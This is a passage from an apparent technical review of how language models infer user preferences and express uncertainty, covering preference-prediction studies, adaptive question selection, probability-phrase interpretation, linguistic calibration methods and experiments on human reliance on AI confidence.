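Fine-tuning did better than retrieval on style. The test measured the probability that the model gave to the actual words in stories by 50 real authors. Compared with using no history, fine-tuning gained 0.473 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 1.6 on average. Retrieval multiplied it by only 1.06. Deng describes the fine-tuning result as a win by 47 points, but these are not percentage points.

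The style advantage disappeared on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, while the gap on absent facts (with both methods told to abstain) widened to 79 points. Fine-tuning also correctly predicted only 31.5% of the star ratings that 50 real reviewers gave to products, while always predicting five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time.

Deng reports that restricting the output to the digits 1 to 5 raised accuracy on the ratings to 100%, and concludes that the model had simply failed to follow the required format. That explanation is hard to accept, because only about a fifth of the answers broke the format, and accuracy was 34% even when the marking was lenient about format. A perfect score at predicting people's ratings more likely indicates a fault in the test.

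### Predicting what a person prefers

Many preferences are not recorded anywhere, so a model has to infer them from other information about the person. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested such inferences with models that are now out of date. Each model received a description of a person and predicted which of two responses that person would prefer, or which answer they had given. It also rated its certainty from 1 to 100. The correct answers were mostly the people's own ratings and survey responses.

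GPT-4, the best model, was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the four datasets was much easier than the others because one of the two options openly matched the description. Without that dataset, the average was 65%.

Stated certainty helped separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. On OpinionQA, a set of political survey questions, GPT-4 was right in 80.4% of the 480 cases where its certainty was high (the threshold was 80) and in 60.2% of the other 2,535. On ratings of chatbot replies, the figures were 90.8% and 70.3%. But high certainty was rare, at 16% of cases on OpinionQA and 12% on the chatbot ratings. GPT-3.5's certainty was useless on the survey questions. It was high in 97% of cases, and only 57% of those predictions were right.

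Often the description did not contain enough information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is little help in predicting which drinks they like. GPT-4 was less often highly certain when it had less information. When Dong and colleagues cut the description to its three most useful features, the number of high-certainty cases on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 239, and with only the least useful feature it fell to 10.

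People who read the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 survey questions, a majority vote of three people was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. When certainty was high, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and the people in 30 of 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing which question to ask

Questions to the user can fill gaps in a model's information about them. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) developed a method that picks the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most.

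Suppose an assistant has to summarise reports for a new user, who is one of two types. From past users, it estimates a 60% chance that this one wants short summaries and a 40% chance that they want detailed ones. It asks whether they usually skip to the conclusion of a report. Of the people who want short summaries, 80% would say yes, compared with 30% of those who want detail. If the user says yes, Bayes' rule gives

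$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.48}{0.60} = 80\%$$

The chance that the user wants detail falls to 20%. If the user says no, the chance that they want short summaries falls to 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

The revised probabilities also change the model's predictions about the user. If 90% of the first type and 20% of the second would prefer a particular short summary, the model starts with a confidence of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% that this user will prefer it. This rises to 76% after a yes and falls to 41% after a no.

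To decide whether the question is worth asking, the assistant compares the entropy now with the average entropy after an answer. The difference is the expected information gain of a question $x$:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(Z \mid \text{answers so far}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Z \mid \text{answers so far and the answer to } x)\bigr]$$

Here $Z$ is the unknown to be inferred, which in the example is the user's type. Its entropy starts at 0.673 nats. A yes, which has a 60% chance, would lower it to 0.500, and a no would lower it to 0.611. The average entropy after the answer is therefore 0.545, and the expected gain is 0.128 nats. If both types would say yes to a question half the time, the gain is zero. The answer is as unpredictable as possible, but that uncertainty is aleatoric and the answer would reveal nothing about the user's type.

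Wang and colleagues fine-tune a language model on many people's past answers until it can predict a person's next answer from their earlier ones. This avoids the unrealistic assumption that people come in two types with known probabilities. Here, $Z$ is a new person's answers to a set of target questions. For each candidate question, the model simulates possible replies and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about $Z$. An agent could use the same calculation to choose a clarifying question about a task.

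Experiments tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on real answers from US survey respondents (OpinionQA) and mathematics students, and on a guessing game about objects. In each trial, the model could choose questions to ask from a set of 20 and had to predict the answers to five others. After asking four questions, it predicted 59.9% of the survey answers correctly. A model with similar training that asked the questions closest in meaning to those five got 50.2%, and the original Llama model with random questions got 40.9%.

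The predictions were also well calibrated on all three datasets. Confidence was close to accuracy after one, four and eight questions, and both rose as the model learned more about the person. This is better evidence than the two levels of certainty from GPT-4, because it compares confidence with accuracy across the whole confidence scale. But it pools everyone in the test, so errors for different groups could cancel out.

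Choosing questions well helped most with uncommon answers. On survey answers that fewer than 30% of respondents gave, the relative gain in accuracy over random questions was about five times as large as on all answers. A fixed questionnaire tends to miss such opinions, and they are also the ones a model is most likely to get wrong if it assumes the user is typical.

The method depends on good probabilities. In the guessing game, choosing questions by the original model's uncertainty lowered its accuracy on the hardest questions by almost 15% compared with choosing at random. The training also requires many earlier people's answers to the same questions, which a survey company or an online tutor may have but a new assistant will not.

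### Keeping a distribution over preferences

People may find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to describe what they want. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian pairwise merging, a method that learns from such choices. It starts with expert models, each trained for one criterion, such as clarity or vivid style. It then estimates how much weight the user gives each criterion and combines the experts' parameters in those proportions.

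The method never settles on a single set of weights while it is learning. It keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets, which starts centred on equal weights, and updates it after each choice with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{user prefers A to B}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the set of weights and $\mathbf{d}$ is how much better A scores than B on each criterion. The user's choices closely follow the scores when $\tau$ is small and are nearly random when it is large.

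In the summary example, suppose the first type weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, and the second weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. Summary A is better on brevity and B on detail, so $\mathbf{d}$ = (1, −1). With $\tau$ = 0.5, the first type would choose A 77% of the time and the second 31%. If the user chooses A, the probability of the first type rises from 60% to 79%, and the average weight on brevity rises from 0.60 to 0.69. The combined model would use 0.69, although neither type has that weight. The real method makes the same kind of update over every possible set of weights, for 16 to 29 criteria.

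Shen and colleagues tested the method on radiology summaries, image captions and stories, with language models simulating six or seven users per task. After 100 choices, these users preferred the personalised model to an equal mixture of the experts in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries, 77% for captions and 64% for stories.

Keeping the distribution over weights did not improve the outputs. The Bayesian version won only 28%, 45% and 43% of comparisons against the simplest alternative, which fits the same Bradley–Terry model but keeps only the single set of weights that best explains the choices. However, the Bayesian version's estimated weights changed less when it was fitted to a different sample of choices, and it provided a measure of their uncertainty.

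That uncertainty estimate has had only limited testing. In simulations, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated preferences came from the same model and starting distribution that the method assumes. Ranges based on the starting distribution alone, without any choices, had similar coverage and width. Ten or 25 choices therefore provided little information about the individual's weights, and the method's main achievement was keeping its ranges wide enough to reflect that.

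### Where the right answers came from

Testing claims about a person requires judging which ones are correct, and several of these studies used a language model to do this.

| Study | Whose facts or preferences | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 150 fictional people, mostly from language models or an existing dataset | Support in three revealed facts, according to Claude |
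| Deng | 50 fictional people for recall, 50 real authors for style, 50 real reviewers for ratings | Answers that Claude wrote from the histories; the authors' words; the reviewers' ratings |
| Dong and colleagues | Mostly real survey respondents and chatbot users | Mostly their own answers and ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | Real survey respondents and students, plus objects in a game | The people's recorded answers; Claude's answers about the objects |
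| Shen and colleagues | Users played by language models | Choices by the same models, which also judged the results |

Automatic labels can be good enough for some purposes. For MirageBench, one person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. By contrast, in the only human check of pairwise merging, one member of the research team judged outputs according to two written descriptions.

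Fictional people are useful for finding faults because the researchers control exactly what information the model receives about them. Tests with fictional people cannot show how often the faults occur in real use, where a person may reveal hundreds of facts, some only by implication. Language models that write personas may also share the stereotypes of the models being tested. A guess that an engineer likes science fiction would then be right more often about fictional engineers than about real ones.

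Simulated users are also more consistent than people. Shen and colleagues discarded ties and any choice that changed when they swapped the order of the two outputs. Real users hesitate, get bored and change their minds, and may have no stable weights for a range to contain. Real survey data have a related limit, since the same person might answer differently a month later.

A correct response about a fictional history can also be of little use to a real person. In the memory comparison, the correct response about a peanut allergy was "never mentioned". A real user may have an allergy they never mentioned, so an assistant planning their meals should ask about allergies.

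Real users could provide much better evidence because they usually know whether a claim about them is true, which makes their feedback more useful here than for factual questions. An assistant could show users the attributes it has stored about them, with its confidence in each, and let them mark the mistakes. Once a user had checked 100 attributes, a developer could roughly estimate the assistant's calibration for that person without asking another model to judge.

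## How people interpret expressions of uncertainty

Accurate confidence can still mislead a reader when the model puts it into words, because people disagree widely about how probable "likely" or "possible" is. Models also attach somewhat different probabilities to these phrases than people do. One recent method picks phrases to match a calibrated confidence, but it relies on a pool of simulated readers rather than the person who will read the answer.

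### The same phrase, different probabilities

Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 Dutch speakers what percentage they attached to each of 29 phrases. Each phrase appeared in an everyday sentence, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked", and participants answered with a slider from 0% to 100%. Answers ranged from 40% to 95% for the Dutch equivalent of "probable", and from 5% to 55% for that of "sometimes". For most phrases, the range was 30 to 40 percentage points. People largely agreed only on extreme words such as "always" and "impossible", for which the range was about 15 points.

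The average probabilities people assigned to opposite phrases did not add up to 100%. "Likely" averaged 75% and "unlikely" 16%, for a total of 91%. On these averages, a treatment that is "likely to work" has a 75% chance of working, but one that is "unlikely to fail" has an 84% chance.

The rest of the sentence also affects how people interpret a phrase. Willems and colleagues deliberately chose neutral sentences, but the average for a phrase still differed by up to 25 points between sentences. Earlier studies they cite found that people give a phrase a higher probability when the event is common, so "likely" should suggest a higher chance of rain in June in Manchester than in Barcelona. Severity has a similar effect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for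 insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to allow for this.

Interpretations also vary between languages. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, had 50 native speakers of each of five languages colour in a grid of 100 squares to match a phrase, and choose phrases to describe such grids. They found no clear one-to-one match between languages. For a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 available phrases, while Mandarin speakers used seven. Some of the differences come from the study's translations, which paired English "likely" with French "possible".

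Willems and colleagues conclude that a fixed table for translating phrases into numbers is infeasible, even if each group had its own. The average numbers that statisticians and other people gave for any phrase differed by at most 4 points, as did those of men and women. Nearly all the disagreement was within the groups, so separate tables would be almost identical and still wrong for many readers. The sample was mostly highly educated, and interpretations may vary more in the general population.

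This finding does not rule out a table of what phrases mean to one person. Older studies that Willems and colleagues cite found that an individual ranks phrases consistently and interprets them in much the same way over time.

### How models interpret the phrases

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) provide the baseline comparison of people and models in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought the statement about her boss was. The sentences combined 14 uncertainty phrases with 60 statements that nobody could check, so that participants' own knowledge would not affect their answers.

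Participants answered in steps of 5 points, and an individual's answer matched a randomly chosen person's only 17.6% of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each phrase would have matched people's answers 27.6% of the time. Ten models, now out of date, answered the same questions. Gemini matched the human answers most often, at 25.4%, and seven of the ten matched them significantly more often than individual people did.

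A model gets a high score on this measure by giving the most common answer, and the models' answers varied less than people's. The score therefore measures how well a model estimates the typical reader's interpretation, which may differ greatly from the user's.

The models did worse with statements they could judge as true or false. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with true and false general-knowledge statements, again asking only what the speaker believed. The six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap. In another test with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models had gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

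A language model's own view of a claim can distort its summary of what someone else wrote. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages about fictional studies, both of which called the finding "probable". In its headline for the study on human causes of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude", but for the one linking vaccines to autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline understates how sure the fictional scientists were, though readers may prefer its caution because vaccines do not cause autism. An assistant could avoid this by reporting the scientists' confidence and giving its own view separately.

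Newer models also order the phrases much as people do, but assign them higher probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) gave eleven phrases to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared their probabilities with averages from 20 older human studies. The models put "possible" at about 51%, against 37% for people. Averaged over "likely" and "unlikely", the models' probabilities were about 5 points higher than people's.

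Petridis and colleagues warn that people will therefore underestimate the probability a model expresses. The effect seemed about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.05). It was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

The warning depends on a model using the same scale to choose phrases as it uses to interpret them. To check this, the researchers gave each model a percentage, asked for a matching phrase, and asked in a separate query what percentage that phrase represented. On average, GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original by 4.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50%.

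The human averages come from studies published by 1990, and people may use the phrases differently now. The experiment also presented the phrases outside sentences, so it does not show whether newer models' own beliefs still affect how they interpret a speaker's words.

### How often a model is right when it uses a phrase

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, study how the uncertainty phrases a model uses relate to its accuracy, using older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier studies and told the models to use such phrases in their answers. They then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were right. The table compares some of the human ratings with the values for GPT-4o on the science questions in SciQ.

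| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o and people mean different things by these phrases. However, the fitted values reflect whether GPT-4o's answers were right on one set of questions, not what it means by the phrases. A model could use "very likely" to mean 85% and still be wrong most of the time when it uses the phrase, because it is overconfident.

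The values are also hard to read as probabilities. All eleven that the paper lists for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, and they range from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled scores. If they were probabilities, the value for "likely" would mean that every answer with that word was wrong.

The fitted values are still useful for finding errors. On school mathematics, they raised the AUROC of GPT-4o's phrases from 0.41 with the human ratings to about 0.6. This suggests that developers need to know both how often the model is right when it uses a phrase and what probability the phrase conveys to the reader, since the wording is calibrated when the two are equal.

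### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to make them equal by rewriting the model's answers. Because readers disagree, their method (RALC) represents a phrase as a distribution of perceived probabilities instead of one number. It uses a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

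$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha+\beta$$

The mean $\mu$ is the average perceived probability. The concentration $\kappa$ is higher when readers agree more closely. The method has five steps:

1. The developer builds a list of phrases. For each phrase, a language model writes 20 sentences, and three small models rate how confident each sentence sounds. Each model rates every sentence three times, which gives up to 180 ratings per phrase, and the developer fits a Beta distribution to them.
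2. The same three models rate how confident a new answer sounds, ignoring whether it is true. Their nine ratings give the answer its own distribution.
3. Platt scaling, fitted to answers with known results, corrects the mean. The concentration stays the same, because there is no correct amount of disagreement to aim for.
4. The system finds the 30 phrases whose means are closest to the corrected one and picks the five whose distributions match best overall.
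5. A language model rewrites the answer with these phrases as a guide.

Suppose a model writes "The treaty was signed in 1648", and the ratings have a mean of 95% and a concentration of 20. The Platt scaling from the earlier example turns 95% into 73%, so the target has $\alpha$ = 0.73 × 20 = 14.6 and $\beta$ = 5.4. If "probably" has a mean of 72% and a similar spread, the new answer might be "The treaty was probably signed in 1648".

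The confidence in step 2 can also come from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, agreement worked best. It reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, compared with 38% to 43% for ratings of the original answer's tone. When the Platt scaling was fitted on a different set of questions, agreement still reduced the error by 30% to 62%. RALC also did better than either telling the model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the target distribution without any phrases.

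These gains are relative, and no human readers judged the rewritten answers. The same three models rated the phrases and scored the results, so the experiment mainly shows that the new wording fits how those models rate such phrases. Their ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.85), but this check was not independent because the models' instructions included human ratings from the same source as the benchmark.

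The spread of the ratings may be a poor measure of how much people disagree, because the ratings come from three models and part of the spread is variation among repeated ratings by the same model. If these models vary less than people do, as the models in the study by Belem and colleagues did, RALC will treat some phrases as clearer than they are.

Yeh and colleagues also report gains of up to 66% on a new measure, Faithfulness Divergence. It treats the distribution $S$ as the readers' belief before they learn whether the answer is right, and $S^*$ as their belief afterwards:

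$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\,\text{KL}(S^* \parallel S)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) here measures how much the belief changes, and lower scores are better. Its drawback is that ambiguous wording also lowers the score. With a mean of 80% and a concentration of 10, an answer scores 1.80 if it is wrong and 0.12 if it is right. With a concentration of 1, which means readers disagree more about the wording, the scores fall to 0.90 and 0.09, even though the wording is no clearer to any of them. Yeh and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic to use alongside calibration error, and the calibration results are the better evidence for the method.

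### Adapting the wording to the reader

Suppose a model's calibrated confidence in an answer is 73%, and it describes the answer as "likely". One reader, Maria, takes "likely" to mean 60%, and another, Tom, takes it to mean 85%. Maria's estimate is 13 points too low and Tom's is 12 points too high. Their average is 72.5%, so a system that uses the average reader's interpretation would score the word as almost perfectly accurate.

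If the system knew how each of them read several phrases, it could do better.

| Phrase | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 55% | 75% |
| Likely | 60% | 85% |
| Very likely | 75% | 95% |

A personalised system would write "very likely" to Maria and "probably" to Tom, and both would interpret their phrase as 75%. The average squared gap between their beliefs and the model's 73% confidence, which is the avoidable part of the Brier penalty, would fall from 0.016 to 0.0004. But if Maria forwarded her answer to Tom, he would read "very likely" as 95%, which is 22 points too high and a larger error than the original "likely" would have caused.

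Ulmer and colleagues argue for adapting expressions of uncertainty to the user. People act differently on the same hedge because they differ in their tolerance for risk, so a system should learn from users' past actions and consider what they already know. Ulmer and colleagues also want models to use similar expressions for similarly probable events, as individual people tend to do. A system could do both by keeping a consistent vocabulary for each user, though users who compared answers would still find different words for the same probability.

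Choosing a phrase by how Maria reads it gives her the right probability, but choosing a stronger one because she has a low tolerance for risk would mislead her about the probability in order to change what she does. A system can instead allow for her caution by explaining what would happen if the answer were wrong.

Models already adapt their wording to the roles in a conversation, though not in a useful way. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions and varied only these roles. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, while in a neutral setting most models expressed it only in words, only in numbers or not at all. Calibration also varied greatly between roles. A developer would have to remove these effects before adjusting for the individual reader.

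Willems and colleagues recommend giving a number, or a number together with a phrase. "73%" would work for both Maria and Tom without any table, and it would keep its meaning when forwarded or translated. Studies have also found that people tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. Ulmer and colleagues object that a number can suggest more precision than the model has, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread it. A rounded figure or a range, such as "roughly 70%" or "at least 70%", partly answers the first objection. The reliability of any number also depends on the model's calibration, which varies widely.

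Another option is one fixed vocabulary for everyone. Sherman Kent, who worked on US intelligence reports, proposed a probability range for each of a set of phrases, and the UK Ministry of Defence has a similar standard. A shared vocabulary lets people compare and forward answers, and an auditor can check whether the answers a model labels "likely" are right as often as the standard implies. But Maria and Tom will probably keep interpreting "likely" in their own ways unless the range appears next to the word, in which case the numbers convey most of the meaning.

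Pairing a number with a phrase seems the best default for written answers, especially ones that several people may read. Wording adapted to the individual is more useful in speech, or for someone who finds percentages difficult.

None of the surveys or experiments with models involved both learning a separate mapping for each reader and testing whether it helped. Yeh and colleagues leave adapting RALC to its audience for future work, and Ulmer and colleagues present personalisation as a research direction. The underlying problem is older than language models. Belem and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by the psychologists Dhami and Wallsten on translating probability phrases between people.

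Collecting a user's ratings of uncertainty phrases would be easy. The Dutch survey took about ten minutes for 29 phrases, so a new user could rate ten in three or four minutes. Inferring the ratings from the user's own messages would be less reliable. Rakotondravony and colleagues found that people gave more extreme values when they interpreted a phrase than when they chose one to describe a given chance, so the way a user writes "likely" may not show how they read it. Ratings based on neutral sentences may also not match how the user reads the same phrases when they describe serious events, such as a possible side effect.

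A proper test would learn each person's table from one set of sentences, then show that person new answers, including some about serious events. Some answers could express the model's confidence using the personal table, others using an average table, and the rest as plain percentages. Researchers could then compare the model's confidence with the probability each person took from the answer. Personal tables would be worth the extra work only if they did better than the percentages.

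## Whether showing uncertainty improves people's decisions

A reader can understand how confident a model is and still make a bad decision. In controlled experiments, showing a model's confidence has not reliably reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) or under-reliance (rejecting right ones). People can learn to correct for biased confidence if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Help that varies with the user's trust has also reduced both kinds of error, though only in small studies.

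### What people believe about a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The 301 US participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o (all now out of date) to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. In one illustration, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, but a reader of the explanation gives it 95%.

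The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

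The overestimation is probably smaller in ordinary use, because most everyday questions are easier than the ones in the study. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants answered yes-or-no reasoning problems themselves. A program generated the problems, so language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Without help, people got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. Five models from 2022 to 2024 overestimated their own accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

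In a second experiment, participants answered questions and stated their confidence, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, some saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. But overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 among those who saw both. If people started with the 66% accuracy and 70% confidence of the first experiment, those who saw both would be right about 72% of the time but believe they were right about 84% of the time.

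| Participants' confidence before help | Change in accuracy | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median, saw the answer | +8.6 points | +7.0 points |
| Below the median, saw the answer and confidence | +11.9 points | +14.1 points |
| Above the median, either kind of help | No gain | No change |

People who were already confident gained nothing. They had less room to improve, but even those who were 100% sure in the first experiment were right only 81% of the time.

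The extra overconfidence is harmless if people only have to pick the right answer, but it costs them money if they also decide how much to stake on it. Sun and colleagues use an economic model to show that the losses from overinvestment can outweigh the benefit of being right more often. Their experiment is a fair test of showing people badly calibrated confidence, but it doesn't test the effect of well-calibrated confidence.

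### Learning to correct a biased signal

People who use the same system repeatedly may learn how far to trust its confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 participants, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots for a second, then saw a simulated AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the displayed confidence was the only useful clue.

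The AI was right half the time for every participant. Each saw one of four kinds of confidence: standard, too high, too low, or reversed (high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong).

| Displayed confidence | Accuracy in the first ten trials | Accuracy in the last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did about as well when the AI's confidence was too high or too low as they did with standard confidence. People who saw the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the last ten trials.

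Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that has the same form as Platt scaling, except that people fit it in their heads:

$$\text{logit}(v) = b + w\,\text{logit}(c)$$

Here $c$ is the displayed confidence and $v$ is the chance the participant gives the AI of being right. The value of $b$ represents general trust, and $w$ is how much weight the participant gives to differences in confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the participant's error:

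$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w(g - v)\,\text{logit}(c)$$

The outcome $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ control how much $b$ and $w$ change. The average participant started with $b$ = 0.60 and $w$ = 0.69, so they would take a displayed 90% to mean 89% and a displayed 50% to mean 65%. If the AI states 90% and is wrong, the average learning rates for mistakes by the overconfident AI (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$) reduce $b$ to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59. The participant would then take 90% to mean 82% and 50% to mean 55%. After 50 trials with this AI, $b$ averaged −1.9, so participants took 50% to mean about 13%.

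Calibration is not strictly necessary for good decisions, because people can learn to correct for a consistent bias as long as the confidence scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. This separation, called discrimination, matters more here, because neither learning nor rescaling can make confidence scores informative if they are the same for every answer.

The signal in this experiment was much better than most real ones. The experiment's design implies that the signal's AUROC was about 0.998 before rounding, so participants only had to find the right cut-off. Stated confidence from Qwen3-8B, the small reasoning model discussed earlier, had an AUROC of only about 0.7. Chatbot users also rarely get immediate feedback, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder without it.

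Learning took time even in these conditions. In the first ten trials, people with the overconfident AI were barely better than chance, and many users will ask a chatbot fewer than ten questions on a subject. Reversed confidence was even harder to learn, with 44% of participants at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. These participants mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence instead of reversing it.

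Learning from experience has an advantage for personalisation because each user sees only the answers to their own questions. If the model's answers to members of group B are right 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence, a member could learn to discount the 80% even if the developer did not know the group existed. But after 20 answers their estimate would still be very rough, and a single correction would not suit a model that is overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another.

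### Confidence indicators in chatbots

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of five indicators or none. The indicators included a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), and links to sources. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

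The indicators had very small effects. The choice of indicator accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in initial trust. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62, so they still thought a doubtful answer was more likely right than wrong. Once they knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust, while correctness made a large difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

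Right and wrong answers both appeared with high and low confidence, so the confidence label gave participants no information about whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore shows how people react to such a label, but not whether an accurate one would help them. Each person also saw only one answer and made no decision based on it.

Interviews with eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, suggest that percentages may not help much partly because people interpret them differently. Some took a figure such as 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

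These readings lead to different decisions. If an answer makes ten claims, someone who thinks 85% of it is accurate expects one or two mistakes and may look for them, while someone who thinks there is an 85% chance that the whole answer is right expects none. Numbers are much less ambiguous than words such as "likely", but users also need an explanation of what a chatbot's number refers to.

### Probabilities and explanations

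A few experiments did measure decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten AI answers were right. Each group of 20 people saw the AI's answers either alone or with one kind of support.

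| Support | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer, and worse than the 60% they would have scored by copying the model every time. Only people who saw the model's explanations scored above 60%. The probabilities may have been poor guides here because the questions were chosen so that 40% of the model's answers were wrong, which could have made a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

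Visual puzzles gave a different result. Among 100 people, accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Accuracy was highest when people saw probabilities, but the four kinds of AI help did not differ significantly. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, though this difference could also be due to chance.

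Explanations may help with logic questions because readers can check each step against the question, which is harder to do with a factual claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that used difficult questions with objective answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response had links to sources or an explanation that contradicted itself.

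### Adapting help to the user's trust

All these experiments gave the same kind of help to everyone in a group. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied the help according to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning which answer was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, based on everything they had seen so far.

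That rating helped to predict what they did on the next problem. In a study with doctors and a simulated AI, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These rates cover only problems where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

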